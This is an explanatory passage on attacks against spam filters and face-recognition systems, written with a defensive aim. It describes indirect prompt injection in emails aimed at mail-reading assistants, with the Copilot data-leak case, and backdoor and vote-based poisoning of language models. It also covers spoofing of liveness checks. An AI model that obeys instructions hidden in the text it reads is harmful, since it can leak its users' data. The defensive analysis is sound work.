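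Large mail providers have since adopted neural networks that serve the same purpose. Google announced in 2023 that Gmail's spam classifier used RETVec, a small network trained to give a word and its misspelled versions nearly the same list of numbers. According to Google, replacing the previous text component with RETVec improved spam detection by 38% and reduced false positives by 19%. The gain can't apply to Gmail's defences as a whole, since they already stopped more than 99.9% of spam, but it suggests that misspellings were still getting past the older component. The tricks in Graham-Cumming's catalogue are mainly of historical interest against Gmail in 2026, though smaller organisations that run older filters may still be exposed to some of them.

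### Rewriting the message

In 2003 Graham thought that rewriting spam in less suspicious language was the only trick likely to work. He didn't expect it to become common, because spammers would have to write well and keep finding phrases that no other spammer had used. Their software could insert random words but not rewrite the message. "It would take AI to do that," he wrote. In 2005 Lowd and Meek similarly mentioned that a language model might turn a list of good words into plausible sentences.

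Language models can now disguise spam by rewriting it. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite spam messages and then ran them through the SpamAssassin filter, which accepted up to 73.7% as legitimate. Replacing words from a dictionary got at most 0.4% through. Rewriting cost about 0.17 cents per message. A spammer would have to pay $17,000 to send a different version to each of 10 million recipients, far more than he could earn from selling pills. But he could buy 1,000 versions for $1.70 and send each one to 10,000 people.

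Afane and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, had language models rephrase phishing emails and found that detection rates fell for every filter they tried, including those of Gmail and Proofpoint. Tests like these usually change little besides the wording, so they measure how much a filter relies on wording, but not how well it would handle a full campaign, in which suspicious servers send thousands of copies and recipients report them as spam.

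Hao and colleagues counted AI-written spam in real mail, but Barracuda had already caught all of it. The count therefore shows that filters stop a great deal of this spam, but not how much they miss. Some attackers seemed to be testing different AI-written wordings on filters, which is the kind of experiment that Lowd and Meek analysed.

Cheap rewriting also weakens two old objections. One was that learning each recipient's good words was impractical. Czybik and colleagues' program tailored emails for about three cents each, and text about a person's work or hobbies is likely to contain words from that person's legitimate mail. The other was Lowd and Meek's point that added words are easy to detect if they form a list. A language model can put them into an ordinary paragraph, which should also help the message get past filters like CRM114 that examine sequences of words.

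Good writing helps a payment fraudster with both the filter and the victim, because he wants his message to sound like an ordinary request from a supplier. Graham suspected that spam in neutral language would sell less, because the people who respond to spam need capital letters and exclamation marks, and that may be true of pills. In either case, the sender still has to tell the victim what to do, such as follow a link, call a number or pay into an account. Graham advised filter writers in 2003 to concentrate on links as the part that a spammer would find hardest to change, and a language model cannot give a newly registered website a good reputation. Now that honest people and spammers may use the same models to write, a message's wording is less useful to a filter than it used to be, and the sender, the links and the reports from other recipients matter more.

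### Text addressed to a model that reads the mail

Defenders can also use a language model to judge what a message is asking for, whatever its wording, which should make the filter harder to fool with padding or synonyms. Many people also use assistants based on such models to summarise, answer or search their mail.

This lets attackers try a new kind of input, sentences written for the language model instead of the recipient. The model receives its operator's instructions and the email as one stream of text, and it cannot always tell them apart. An attacker might therefore claim that the message has already passed a security check, or tell an assistant to add a false warning to its summary. NIST's catalogue calls this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't use the model directly but relies on someone else to give it the text.

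The attack differs from padding in three ways that matter for a threat model. A successful instruction can decide the result alone, whereas a good word only shifts the score a little. The attacker does not need to know which words are common in the recipient's mail. The attacker could also gain more, because an assistant may be able to do more than choose a folder. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its users' mail and documents. A single email could have made it leak company data without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

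Attackers who put instructions for a language model in an email often want to hide them from the human reader, for instance in white text on a white background, as spammers did with random words in 2003. Graham-Cumming advised then that the filter should process only what the user can see, and this applies equally to a language model. It doesn't help when the instruction is in plain view, perhaps worded as an ordinary request. Developers can also train models to ignore instructions inside emails, which reduces the problem without removing it.

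The operator can also limit what a successful instruction can achieve. If the model's output is only one part of the score, the sender checks and blocklists can still stop the message, just as SpamAssassin's other rules caught most of the spam whose images got past the OCR. If an assistant must ask its user before it forwards a document or opens a link, the attacker has to fool a person as well.

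## Corrupting what the filter learns

Many spam filters retrain on incoming mail and on their users' reports, and spammers can supply both. In a poisoning attack, a spammer uses this influence so that the filter makes mistakes later. Padding or rewording messages, by contrast, leaves the filter itself unchanged.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley studied how much damage an attacker could do just by sending mail. They assume that the attacker can control some of the data on which the victim's filter trains, which they call the contamination assumption. They also assume that he can write anything in the body of a message but cannot choose its headers, and that the filter always trains on his messages as spam.

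The assumption fits most ways of retraining. A filter that trains on all incoming mail will train on the attacker's messages. If people label the training messages by hand, they will correctly label his as spam, which is what he wants. Even if the filter trains only on its mistakes, he may be able to write messages that it misclassifies.

### How correctly labelled spam does damage

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, the free filter that Wittel and Wu had padded messages against. It gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Leaving out a small correction for rare words, the score is

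*s* ÷ (*s* + *h*),

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of ham messages that do. Suppose that SpamBayes has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and then learns 101 more spam messages that each contain all three of the words below. The counts are invented.

| Word | Ham containing it | Spam containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
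| "Thursday" | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| "agenda" | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| "surveyor" | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

All three words start as equally good evidence of ham. The attack barely affects "Thursday", but it turns "surveyor" into strong evidence of spam because so few other messages contain the word. Most words appear in far fewer than 1% of the messages, so an attacker can do a lot of harm with 1% of them.

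Nelson and colleagues showed that adding another word to an attack message never makes the victim's next legitimate message look less like spam. The attacker should therefore include every word that the legitimate message might contain. He can send a whole dictionary if he knows nothing about that message, but needs only its words if he knows what it will say.

### The dictionary attack

The test mail came from the TREC 2005 collection, which has 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages and is based on real email from the energy company Enron. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, added attack messages, and counted the errors it made on ham it had not seen.

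One version of the attack message contained an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early internet discussion system, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham. The researchers judged that most users would then gain nothing from the filter, because they would have to search their junk folders for real mail or switch the filter off, and would see the spammer's advertisements either way.

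The attack is larger than the figure of 1% suggests. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 attack messages, or 2% of the total, contained between 6.4 and 7 times as many tokens (words and other pieces of text that the filter counts) as all the original mail. An ordinary message therefore averaged about 290 tokens, and an attack message at least 90,000.

Justin Mason, the SpamAssassin developer, was not very alarmed. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) pointed out that somebody had published a very similar attack in 2004 and that he had not seen spammers use it since. He suggested limiting the number of tokens a filter learns from each message. With a limit of 1,000, for example, the attacker would have to split each 90,000-word message into 90 parts. The attacker's 101 messages would become about 9,000, nearly as many as the rest of the training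 set, although he could send fewer by leaving out words his victims seldom use.

Spammers may also have lacked a reason to corrupt what filters learn. A spammer who ruins a company's filter does all the work himself, but every other spammer who writes to that company benefits as much as he does. If he pads his own messages instead, only he benefits.

### The focused attack

In a focused attack, the rival bidder tries to block one competing offer by filling his spam with words he expects that offer to contain, such as the names of the other company, its products and its employees. He has to avoid words that his own offer will use, or the filter may block his offer too.

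To test this, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 ham messages at random as targets. For each one, they trained SpamBayes on a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and simulated an attacker who guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words and sent 300 messages, the filter changed its label for 12 of the 20 targets, or 60%. With so few targets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. (The paper describes 300 messages as 16% of the training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) A well-informed attacker could get the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

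Partial guesses work because the words the attacker guesses correctly become much more suspicious, while the others become only slightly less so. The others become less suspicious because the filter has now trained on more spam without them. In this inbox, 300 extra spam messages reduce the share of spam that contains a word he missed by only about a ninth.

Barreno and colleagues warn that a failure nobody notices can be more dangerous than one that makes users abandon a system. A buyer will look for the cause if his filter blocks a third of his mail, but if it blocks only one of five offers, he may assume that that company decided not to bid.

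### Testing a message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which measures what each new message does to the filter before allowing it into the training data:

1. Draw 20 messages at random for training and 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Compare how many of the 50 test messages each filter gets wrong.
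4. Repeat with four more random draws and average the results.
5. Reject the new message if it does too much harm.

The training set is tiny so that one message can make a visible difference. Every dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two figures therefore caught all the dictionary messages without rejecting any of the ordinary spam. The experiment was preliminary, and the attacker did not try to stay below the cut-off.

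The defence could not tell focused messages from ordinary spam. A dictionary message makes the filter more likely to block nearly all ham, so the damage shows up in any sample of 50 messages. A focused message is aimed at an offer that has not arrived yet, and the filter may treat all 50 test messages as before. A buyer might improve his chances of detecting the attack by including last year's offers in the test, but he would have to guess which messages somebody might want to block.

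A second defence moved the thresholds to allow for the higher scores that a dictionary attack causes. It stopped SpamBayes from labelling any ham as spam, but the filter then labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox.

### False reports at large mail providers

The attacker in these experiments could not make the filter learn his messages as ham, but anyone with a mailbox at a large provider can try to do so by marking a message as "not spam".

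In June 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and several others over what it believed was one of the largest spam attacks ever on Hotmail. The company alleged that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate (Scarrow, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, 2010). Microsoft used the reporting programmes involved to help tune its spam filter (Dark Reading, *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*). Mizhen had settled an earlier Microsoft lawsuit, filed in 2003, by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop spamming Hotmail users (Virus Bulletin, *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter*, 2010).

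In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, so that the provider took longer to block the computers sending it. Their method for grouping suspicious accounts identified 1.1 million that were potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. If that rate applies to honest accounts, a provider with 100 million of them would wrongly flag 170,000. Ignoring a suspicious account's votes would therefore be safer than closing the account.

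The practice continued at Gmail. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, a survey based on his work at Google, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any succeeded, but the groups evidently thought it was worth trying.

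Marketers who send unsolicited sales email have bought a milder version of the same service, though many of them would deny being spammers. "Warm-up" networks exchange messages among their members' accounts and generate fake signs of interest, so that the filter treats a new sender's mail as wanted. The operator of one network said it worked with more than 80,000 accounts at any given time. It closed the network in January 2023 after Google threatened to cut off its access to Gmail's API.

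False reports can also get legitimate mail blocked. According to Google's *Gmail Program Policies*, when users mark a sender's mail as spam, Gmail becomes more likely to treat that sender's later messages as spam. For a shop that sends 5,000 newsletters a day, Google's 0.3% limit on such reports is 15, so a competitor with 15 accounts on the mailing list could reach it if every report counted equally. Bursztein found people on a criminal forum discussing how to use Google against a competitor, and advises providers never to penalise anyone based on user reports alone.

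Providers have to discount honest mistakes anyway. Network Solutions, which hosts email for businesses, says that its customers often report mail from Amazon, Facebook and Twitter as spam. The company is unlikely to overturn a verdict that 90% of reports support. Fastmail's *What if “This is spam” really isn't?* says that most providers look for more than one report before they act. These rules protect against one careless or dishonest user, but not against someone who controls most of the accounts that vote on a message.

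Bursztein therefore recommends limiting how much training data any one user or IP address can supply. He also recommends running each new classifier alongside the old one to see how much has changed, and releasing it only if it correctly labels a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. This test has the same weakness as Reject On Negative Impact, because an attack on one sender or one unusual message may not change how the classifier labels anything in the set.

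### Newer systems that learn from feedback

With SpamBayes, large providers can reasonably hope that honest users' mail will outweigh any attacker's. The filter's scores depend on shares of the mail, so if there is a hundred times as much mail, an attacker needs about a hundred times as many messages to change a word's score by the same amount.

A large training set may protect language models much less. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) studies backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly the same however much clean data the model trained on. This may be because clean data almost never contains the trigger, so adding more does not counteract the poisoned examples. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they rarely contain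 the trigger either. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) used poisoned training data to make a language model misclassify security alerts, a task much like spam filtering.

An attacker may be able to corrupt a model by voting on its answers, without writing any training examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied a chatbot that learns from its users' upvotes and downvotes. The attacker gets the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, and rewards it when it picks the false one. A few hundred such votes were enough to make a small model repeat invented facts to other users, with little effect on its general abilities. In the main experiments, however, poisoned examples made up 10% of the 2,000 used for training, a much larger share than one person could normally supply to a popular service.

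There is less direct evidence about spam filters built on language models. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) reports that filters based on two early models, GPT-2 and BERT, are vulnerable to "data poisoning". But Tang and Li simulated poisoning by training the filters on one collection of messages and testing them on another, without adding any harmful examples, so their result shows how the filters perform on unfamiliar mail, not how they perform when an attacker tampers with their training.

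Some malware detectors have a similar problem because they learn from labels that antivirus programs assign to files. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attacker who submits altered files to a public labelling service so that they receive the wrong label. Other developers may then collect the files and use them to train detectors that the attacker knows nothing about and has no access to. A spam filter that learns from other organisations' labels could inherit errors in the same way.

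*WAPP* (2026) tests a firewall that learns what normal requests to a website look like. Its first filter let through 40 of 116 poisoned records, and later stages reduced the contamination further. Ignoring values that appeared too rarely was one of the simplest checks and one of the most useful. The data were synthetic, and the paper states that the result does not imply resistance to every attacker who adapts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) seeks mathematical guarantees against attackers who adapt while a model is still learning, but its experiment on human feedback used only a simple model of people's ratings.

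### When to expect poisoning

For a spammer, poisoning is mainly a fixed cost that raises the success rate of all the messages he sends through one filter. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pill seller needs 10,000 accounts at 10 cents each, and that their votes would double his sales from 24 to 48 per 10 million messages. He spends $1,000 and earns an extra $1,200, for a profit of $200. If the filter covers only enough inboxes for him to send a million messages, he earns an extra $120 and loses $880 overall.

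Poisoning therefore belongs near the top of the threat model for a large shared filter, especially if accounts are cheap. If requiring a phone number raises the price of an account to $1, the pill seller has to send more than 83 million messages to recover his costs. Automatic retraining also helps him, because votes that take effect within hours can rescue a campaign already running. If the provider ignores votes from accounts less than a month old, the seller has to keep 10,000 accounts open for a month without attracting attention. Never retraining would remove the threat, but the filter would soon fall behind ordinary spam.

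A small company that runs its own filter can usually treat poisoning by spammers as a low priority. The rival bidder is a bigger concern, because he needs to affect only one inbox and one contract may be worth more to him than millions of delivered advertisements. A company expecting valuable offers can stop the filter from learning from outside mail well before it invites bids, and have someone check the junk folder before the deadline.

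## Who wants to fool face recognition, and why

A spammer always wants his messages to pass for legitimate mail, but people who try to fool face recognition want one of two opposite errors. Impersonation requires a false positive, in which the system mistakes someone for a particular other person. Concealment requires a false negative, in which the system fails to recognise him.

Suppose the passport thief raises his score against the passport photograph from 0.20 to 0.55. A banned football fan puts on a cap and glasses, which lower his score against his watchlist photograph from 0.80 to 0.55.

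| Threshold | Thief, scoring 0.55 | Banned fan, scoring 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Gets the account | Sets off the alarm |
| 0.60 | Rejected | Walks in |

A stricter match threshold stops a thief who is posing as someone else, but lets in a banned fan who is trying not to be recognised. A building that uses the same cameras to admit staff and to look for banned visitors therefore needs two thresholds. A stadium looking for banned fans can't lower its threshold very far without setting off thousands of false alarms, and this limit helps anyone trying to avoid recognition.

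A wanted man who travels on someone else's passport needs face recognition to make two different errors. It has to wrongly match him to the passport photograph and fail to match him to his own picture on the border police's watchlist.

### Seven people with a reason to try

| Party | Error needed | What success is worth | Number of tries | Is a person watching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen phone | Match with its owner | The phone, and whatever its apps open | About five before it demands a passcode | No |
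| Fraudster opening accounts | Match with an identity document | What he can borrow or move | One or two per document | Usually not |
| Launderer | Match with many account holders, repeatedly | A cut of every transfer | Thousands | No |
| Traveller with another person's passport | Match with its photograph | Entry to a country | One per journey | Yes |
| Banned person at a guarded entrance | No match with the watchlist | Seeing the match, or a chance to commit a crime | One per event | Yes |
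| Protester | No match, then or later | Avoiding arrest or dismissal | None to spare, since one match is enough | Often |
| Minor at an age check | An estimated age above the limit | Use of a website or app | Many | No |

Apple puts the chance that a random person's face will unlock an iPhone at less than one in a million, so a thief is very unlikely to unlock a stolen phone with his own face. He needs a likeness of the owner, and has to use it before the owner locks the phone remotely. Learning the passcode is easier. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* described thieves who watched people type their passcodes in bars and then took their phones.

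The traveller can choose whom to impersonate. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to random pairs of people, but if a smuggler has 500 borrowed passports to choose from, the chance that at least one would match the traveller is about 5%. The chance is higher if the smuggler picks owners of the traveller's sex, age and origin. An officer may also look at the passport, but when the psychologist David White and his colleagues tested Australian passport officers in 2014, the officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

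Merely confusing the software doesn't help this traveller, because a failed match sends him to an officer. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that a driver who alters his licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it only guarantees that a person will look at the picture.

At the guarded entrance, where guards require visible faces but don't know who is banned, a banned group can probably get someone in if enough members try. Suppose the cameras recognise each disguised member 90% of the time. If 20 members try and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The protester, however, has to get past every camera on her route. If each of 20 cameras has only a 10% chance of recognising her, independently of the others, she has a 12% chance of getting past them all. The police can also keep the recordings and search them again with better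 software.

### The Vietnamese laundering case

Money launderers need many bank accounts in other people's names, and in Vietnam they also need to pass face checks as the account holders. Since July 2024, the country's central bank has required a biometric check on online transfers of more than 10 million dong, about $390 (Central Banking, *Vietnam mandates biometric verification for many online transactions*).

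In 2025 police in Thai Binh, a province in northern Vietnam, brought a case against 21 people over KUBET, a gambling website with more than a million accounts. According to VietnamPlus' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering*, the ring hired people to open bank accounts, into which gamblers paid their stakes. A suspect in Taiwan then moved the money between accounts to hide where it came from. When a transfer was large enough to require a face check, the ring used an AI-generated video of the account holder. The police froze over 500 accounts and estimated that the ring laundered more than 1 trillion dong ($39.2 million) between September 2024 and April 2025.

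Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder $39M* gives a different account, citing police in Ninh Binh province. It reports 14 arrests and 1,000 frozen accounts, but the method is similar and the total laundered is the same, 1 trillion dong. Both police forces called their case the first of its kind in Vietnam. The reports may describe two rings or parts of one.

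In the Ninh Binh version, the leader hired local people to open accounts in their own names and had each submit a 30-second video of their face, which he used to make the fakes. The ring then ran the accounts "without the owners' knowledge", so the owners had helped set up the fraud but may not have known about individual transfers.

A bank that checks faces usually assumes that its customer will help prevent fraud. An honest customer doesn't give strangers videos to copy, notices transfers he didn't make, and complains about them. The Vietnamese account holders had sold their cooperation, so the bank lost all three protections. The face comparison was correct, because the video did show the account holder's face, and the only error was that the liveness check accepted the video as live.

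Even a perfect liveness check would not stop launderers who use real people's faces. In SGGP's *Experts warn against careless personal data sharing in surge of bank frauds*, the security expert Ngo Minh Hieu says that fake videos work only against banks with weak checks. For banks with stronger checks, gangs house young, poor people and pay them to show their faces to the app whenever a scan is required. The face comparison and the liveness check both work correctly, but the launderer still gets the transfer. Some of these people may be victims too. SGGP's *Banks, regulators tighten security as high-tech fraud escalates* reports police warnings that criminals hold people captive to use their faces.

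### What a face costs and what it earns

Ngo says students and low earners sell an identity and a face video for 500,000 to 1 million dong ($20–39). Index.vn's *Police warn after groups gather residents at halls to open bank accounts* reports that other recruiters gather residents in halls and photograph their faces in bulk, paying from 200,000 to several million dong per account. Đức Huy's *Công an sẽ điều tra các tài khoản ngân hàng* (2026) describes job advertisements offering about $1,000 a month to people who will open several accounts and pass the face checks themselves.

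An account can earn a launderer far more than that. VnEconomy (2026) reports that a ring in Ha Tinh province used 266 accounts to move over 1 trillion dong in just over two months of 2026. That is about $143,000 per account, although the total may count the same money several times as it moved between accounts. Assuming for illustration that the ring kept 1%, each account brought in $1,430. Police also seized 266 phones used only for laundering, which suggests that each account had its own phone, in which case a bank that looked for many accounts on a single phone would have missed them.

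Some people supply their faces without being paid or knowing why. Huỳnh (2026), in *Người dân thường xuyên xác thực khuôn mặt trên điện thoại*, reports that police have warned about offers of free gifts to anyone who agrees to a face scan. Ngo adds that lending apps, which often require identity cards and face videos from borrowers, may leak or sell this data. These people are still on the bank's side and may complain when they notice something wrong.

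A bank could have foreseen the paid accomplices, because launderers were buying accounts long before the face rule. The Investor's *Police bust massive bank account trading ring* describes a group that had borrowed, rented or bought about 3,000 accounts from more than 600 people since 2020. Under the new rule, launderers needed a face as well as a password, and the same people could sell both.

The bank therefore needs checks that still work when the customer is lying. If the Thai Binh ring used only the 500 accounts that police froze, its monthly flow of 200 billion dong comes to about $15,700 per account, which is suspicious for a student even if the face matches. The authorities can also deter the sellers. Selling or renting out an account can bring up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 500 million dong, about $19,000, according to Index.vn's *Police summon suspect linked to illicit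 bank account trading*. Even a 1% chance of the maximum fine is an expected loss of $190, several times what a seller gets for a face video. The penalties deter only people who know about the risk, so publicity matters. In April 2026 police charged eight people aged 18 to 30 with laundering for allegedly opening and leasing accounts (Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam charges 8 in bank account scheme linked to Cambodia cyber fraud* (2026)).

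The face rule hindered some criminals. VnEconomy (2026) reports that another gambling ring switched heavily to prepaid phone cards for deposits in response. But suppliers also appeared for criminals who kept using bank accounts. In June 2026, police in Thanh Hoa province charged eight people over a trade in more than 1,000 accounts, some sold or rented with software for getting past the face check. Báo Công Thành Phố Hồ Chí Minh's *Bài 1* (2026), from the city's police newspaper, describes separate roles for software developers, account collectors, distributors and users, much like the specialisation in the spam trade.

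It is unclear how many of those account holders willingly took part. The newspaper says the group collected and traded accounts, but it also calls the phones' owners victims. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026) treats the accounts as stolen. The difference matters to a bank because warning customers helps against theft but not against customers who are taking part in the fraud.

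### Age checks: small motives and large numbers

A minor at an age check has much less to gain than a launderer, but there are far more minors than launderers. Many checks use age estimation rather than face recognition. The program estimates a person's age from their face, without comparing it with a stored photograph or identifying the person. Any adult's face will therefore do, so a minor can have an older brother take the test for him.

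Some minors pass without any trick. In tests that NIST published in 2024, the most accurate program's estimates from visa photographs were wrong by 3.1 years on average. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about four years, which gives these chances of passing:

| True age | Must look 18 | Must look 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23% | 0.6% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
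| 22 | 84% | 23% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 89% |

A website that wants to keep out 17-year-olds can require an estimated age of at least 25, but it must then offer most 22-year-olds another way to prove their age, such as an identity document. That gives a minor a second check to attack, perhaps with a parent's driving licence.

Britain began enforcing age checks for pornography and some other content on 25 July 2025. The Age Verification Providers Association, the industry's trade body, reported an extra five million checks a day. If minors were trying to cheat in 1% of them, that would be 50,000 attempts a day. Within days, users of the chat service Discord reported passing its face check by showing the camera a character from the video game *Death Stranding*, whose expression a player can control.

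Most teenagers would not spend a week looking for such a trick, but once one person posts it online, everyone else can copy it in minutes. A defender who estimates how much effort an individual minor will make should also estimate how quickly the easiest method will spread and how quickly the website can block it.

The easiest method may be to avoid the classifier altogether. Proton VPN, whose service can make a British visitor appear to be abroad, said hourly sign-ups from Britain rose by more than 1,400% when the rules took effect. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) also links the rules to more searches for ways around them. Neither source shows how many of these people were minors. Adults had their own reasons to avoid the checks, such as the risk of a data leak. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach at a supplier might have exposed identity photographs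 of about 70,000 users.

Australia went further in December 2025 by barring under-16s from major social media platforms. Its online safety regulator said in January 2026 that the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure indicates how many people may have a motive to get round the rule, but doesn't measure how many succeeded.

An adult can also gain from looking younger than he is. The gaming platform Roblox has required an age check for chat since January 2026 and restricts conversations between age groups, partly to keep adults away from children. An adult who wants to contact children must either get the program to underestimate his age or use an account that a child has already verified. *Wired* found such accounts on sale for as little as $4. Raising the age threshold from 18 to 25, which helps keep children off an adult website, would make it easier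 for this adult to be classed as a minor.

### How common is face fraud?

Police cases show that criminals beat face checks on real systems, but not how often. Vietnam's central bank has flagged nearly 300,000 customers for suspected fraud and blocked transactions worth $56.9 million, according to VnEconomy's *Some 154 million bank accounts cleaned*. Those figures cover all kinds of fraud. Biometric Update reports that fraudulent accounts fell by 72% after the face rule, but not how they were counted. Launderers prefer accounts that the real owner opened and then rented out. These may well look genuine, so the count could have missed many of them.

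The World Economic Forum's paper examines the tools available for fraud rather than how often fraud occurs. It covers 17 programs for swapping one face for another and eight for feeding false images into a camera's data stream. Five of the 17 could swap faces in real time, and three of those could also send the result into a live check. But the assessment of the face-swapping programs relies entirely on their makers' documentation and websites, so these capabilities are the makers' claims. According to the paper, most of the eight camera programs had limited ability to beat modern checks reliably. This is a weaker claim than its opening statement that some tools can already undermine identity checks.

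The paper's figures for growth in attacks come from companies that sell defences. iProov reported a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024, and Jumio reported an 88% rise in 2025. Index.vn's *Biometric authentication no longer secure as cybercriminals can bypass bank security systems* quotes another iProov estimate that camera spoofing attacks were more than 25 times as common in 2024 as in 2023. A 783% increase means 8.8 times as many attacks, so iProov's two figures for 2024 differ by a factor of almost three, depending on which attacks it counts.

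A count of detected attacks can also rise when attacks per customer stay the same. For example, a vendor that doubles its customers and raises its detection rate from 20% to 80% will record eight times as many attacks. Growth rates also don't show the starting number, so a rise from 1 attack to 9 looks the same as a rise from 10,000 to 90,000.

These figures are reasonable evidence that criminals are trying injection attacks more often, especially because several vendors and the police report the same trend. They are too weak to estimate a particular bank's losses. The bank would do better to thoroughly investigate a sample of its new accounts and count the false ones. In September 2026, the identity-checking company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo proposed common terms for selfie fraud (Singal (2026), in *Beyond ‘deepfake’*), which might eventually make vendors' counts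 easier to compare.

Concealment is even harder to count. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its live face recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces, gave ten false alerts and led to 962 arrests. These figures don't show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised, because a successful concealment triggers no alert.

### When hiding is legitimate

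Some people who want to avoid recognition may be in the right. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from pictures online, apparently with face recognition, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, which he would have been protecting if he had hidden his face.

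Private watchlists can be unfair too. In 2022 Radio City Music Hall in New York used face recognition to turn away a lawyer who was accompanying her daughter's Girl Scout troop. The venue's owner had banned every lawyer at firms that were suing it, including those who, like her, were not working on the case.

Operators reply that cameras can't protect the public if the people they are looking for are allowed to cover their faces. The Metropolitan Police points to its arrests and low number of false alerts, and says it immediately deletes the biometric data of people who don't match its watchlist. In 2025 the British government proposed making it an offence to conceal one's identity at certain protests, with exceptions for health, religion and work. It argued that masks help violent protesters escape prosecution.

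The operators' case is strongest when the watchlist contains only people wanted for serious crimes and an independent body can check who is on it. It is much weaker when the operator can add critics or opposing lawyers. A broad list also makes the system less effective, because it gives more harmless people a reason to hide. If 1,000 people at a march wear masks for privacy and five of them are wanted for violence, guards who stop masked people at random will find a wanted person only once in 200 stops on average.

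## Showing the camera a photo, a screen or a mask

The passport thief's own face scores 0.20 against the passport photograph. If he holds a picture of the owner up to his phone, the score might rise to 0.80, because the face in the picture is the owner's. Only the liveness check can then stop him from getting into the account. This is a presentation attack, in which the attacker shows the camera something false and leaves the rest of the system alone. In ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard on such attacks, the term also covers disguises if the wearer intends to defeat the system, and a liveness check is called "presentation attack detection".

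### Fakes in order of cost

This table ranks the main kinds roughly by cost, counting skill as well as materials.

| What the camera sees | What the attacker needs | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | One clear picture of the victim | Flatness, paper texture, visible edges, no blinking |
| Video on a screen | A recording of the victim, or software that animates a picture | Flatness, glare, ripples from the screen's pixels, a wrong response to a prompt |
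| Paper mask | A life-size picture shaped to fit a head | Creases, paper texture, cheeks that don't move |
| Silicone mask | A scan or many pictures of the victim, and a skilled maker | The way it reflects light, edges around the eyes and mouth, no pulse |
| Make-up | A skilled artist, and usually some resemblance to the victim | Unnatural colour or texture |
| Patterned glasses or another accessory | Knowledge of the recognition model, or a good substitute for it | The pattern itself |

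The thief already has his victim's photograph in the passport. A check that waits for a blink will stop a photograph, but not a video. If the thief plays the video on a screen, the screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera's and produce ripples across the picture. Most screens also give off hardly any near-infrared light, so an infrared camera shows a dark rectangle where the face should be.

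A mask has depth, and its wearer can turn his head on request, but the mask isn't living skin. Blood absorbs light, so a face changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and software can sometimes detect this in ordinary video. A thick mask hides the change, but so can bad light or heavy video compression.

Someone wearing make-up or patterned glasses has a real face with depth, skin and a pulse, so a check that tests only for a live person should accept them. The face comparison has to catch them instead.

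### What each liveness check assumes

A passive check analyses a picture or video without asking the user to do anything extra. An active check makes the user respond, for example by blinking or turning their head. Some checks need only software, while others use special sensors or lights.

| Check | How it works | What it assumes the attacker can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Passive software | A neural network that has learned from real faces and fakes scores the image | Make a fake unlike those in the training data |
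| Prompts | The app asks for a movement, ideally a random one | Produce that movement in time |
| Flashing colours | The phone's screen changes colour, and software examines the reflection | Reflect the light as a real face would |
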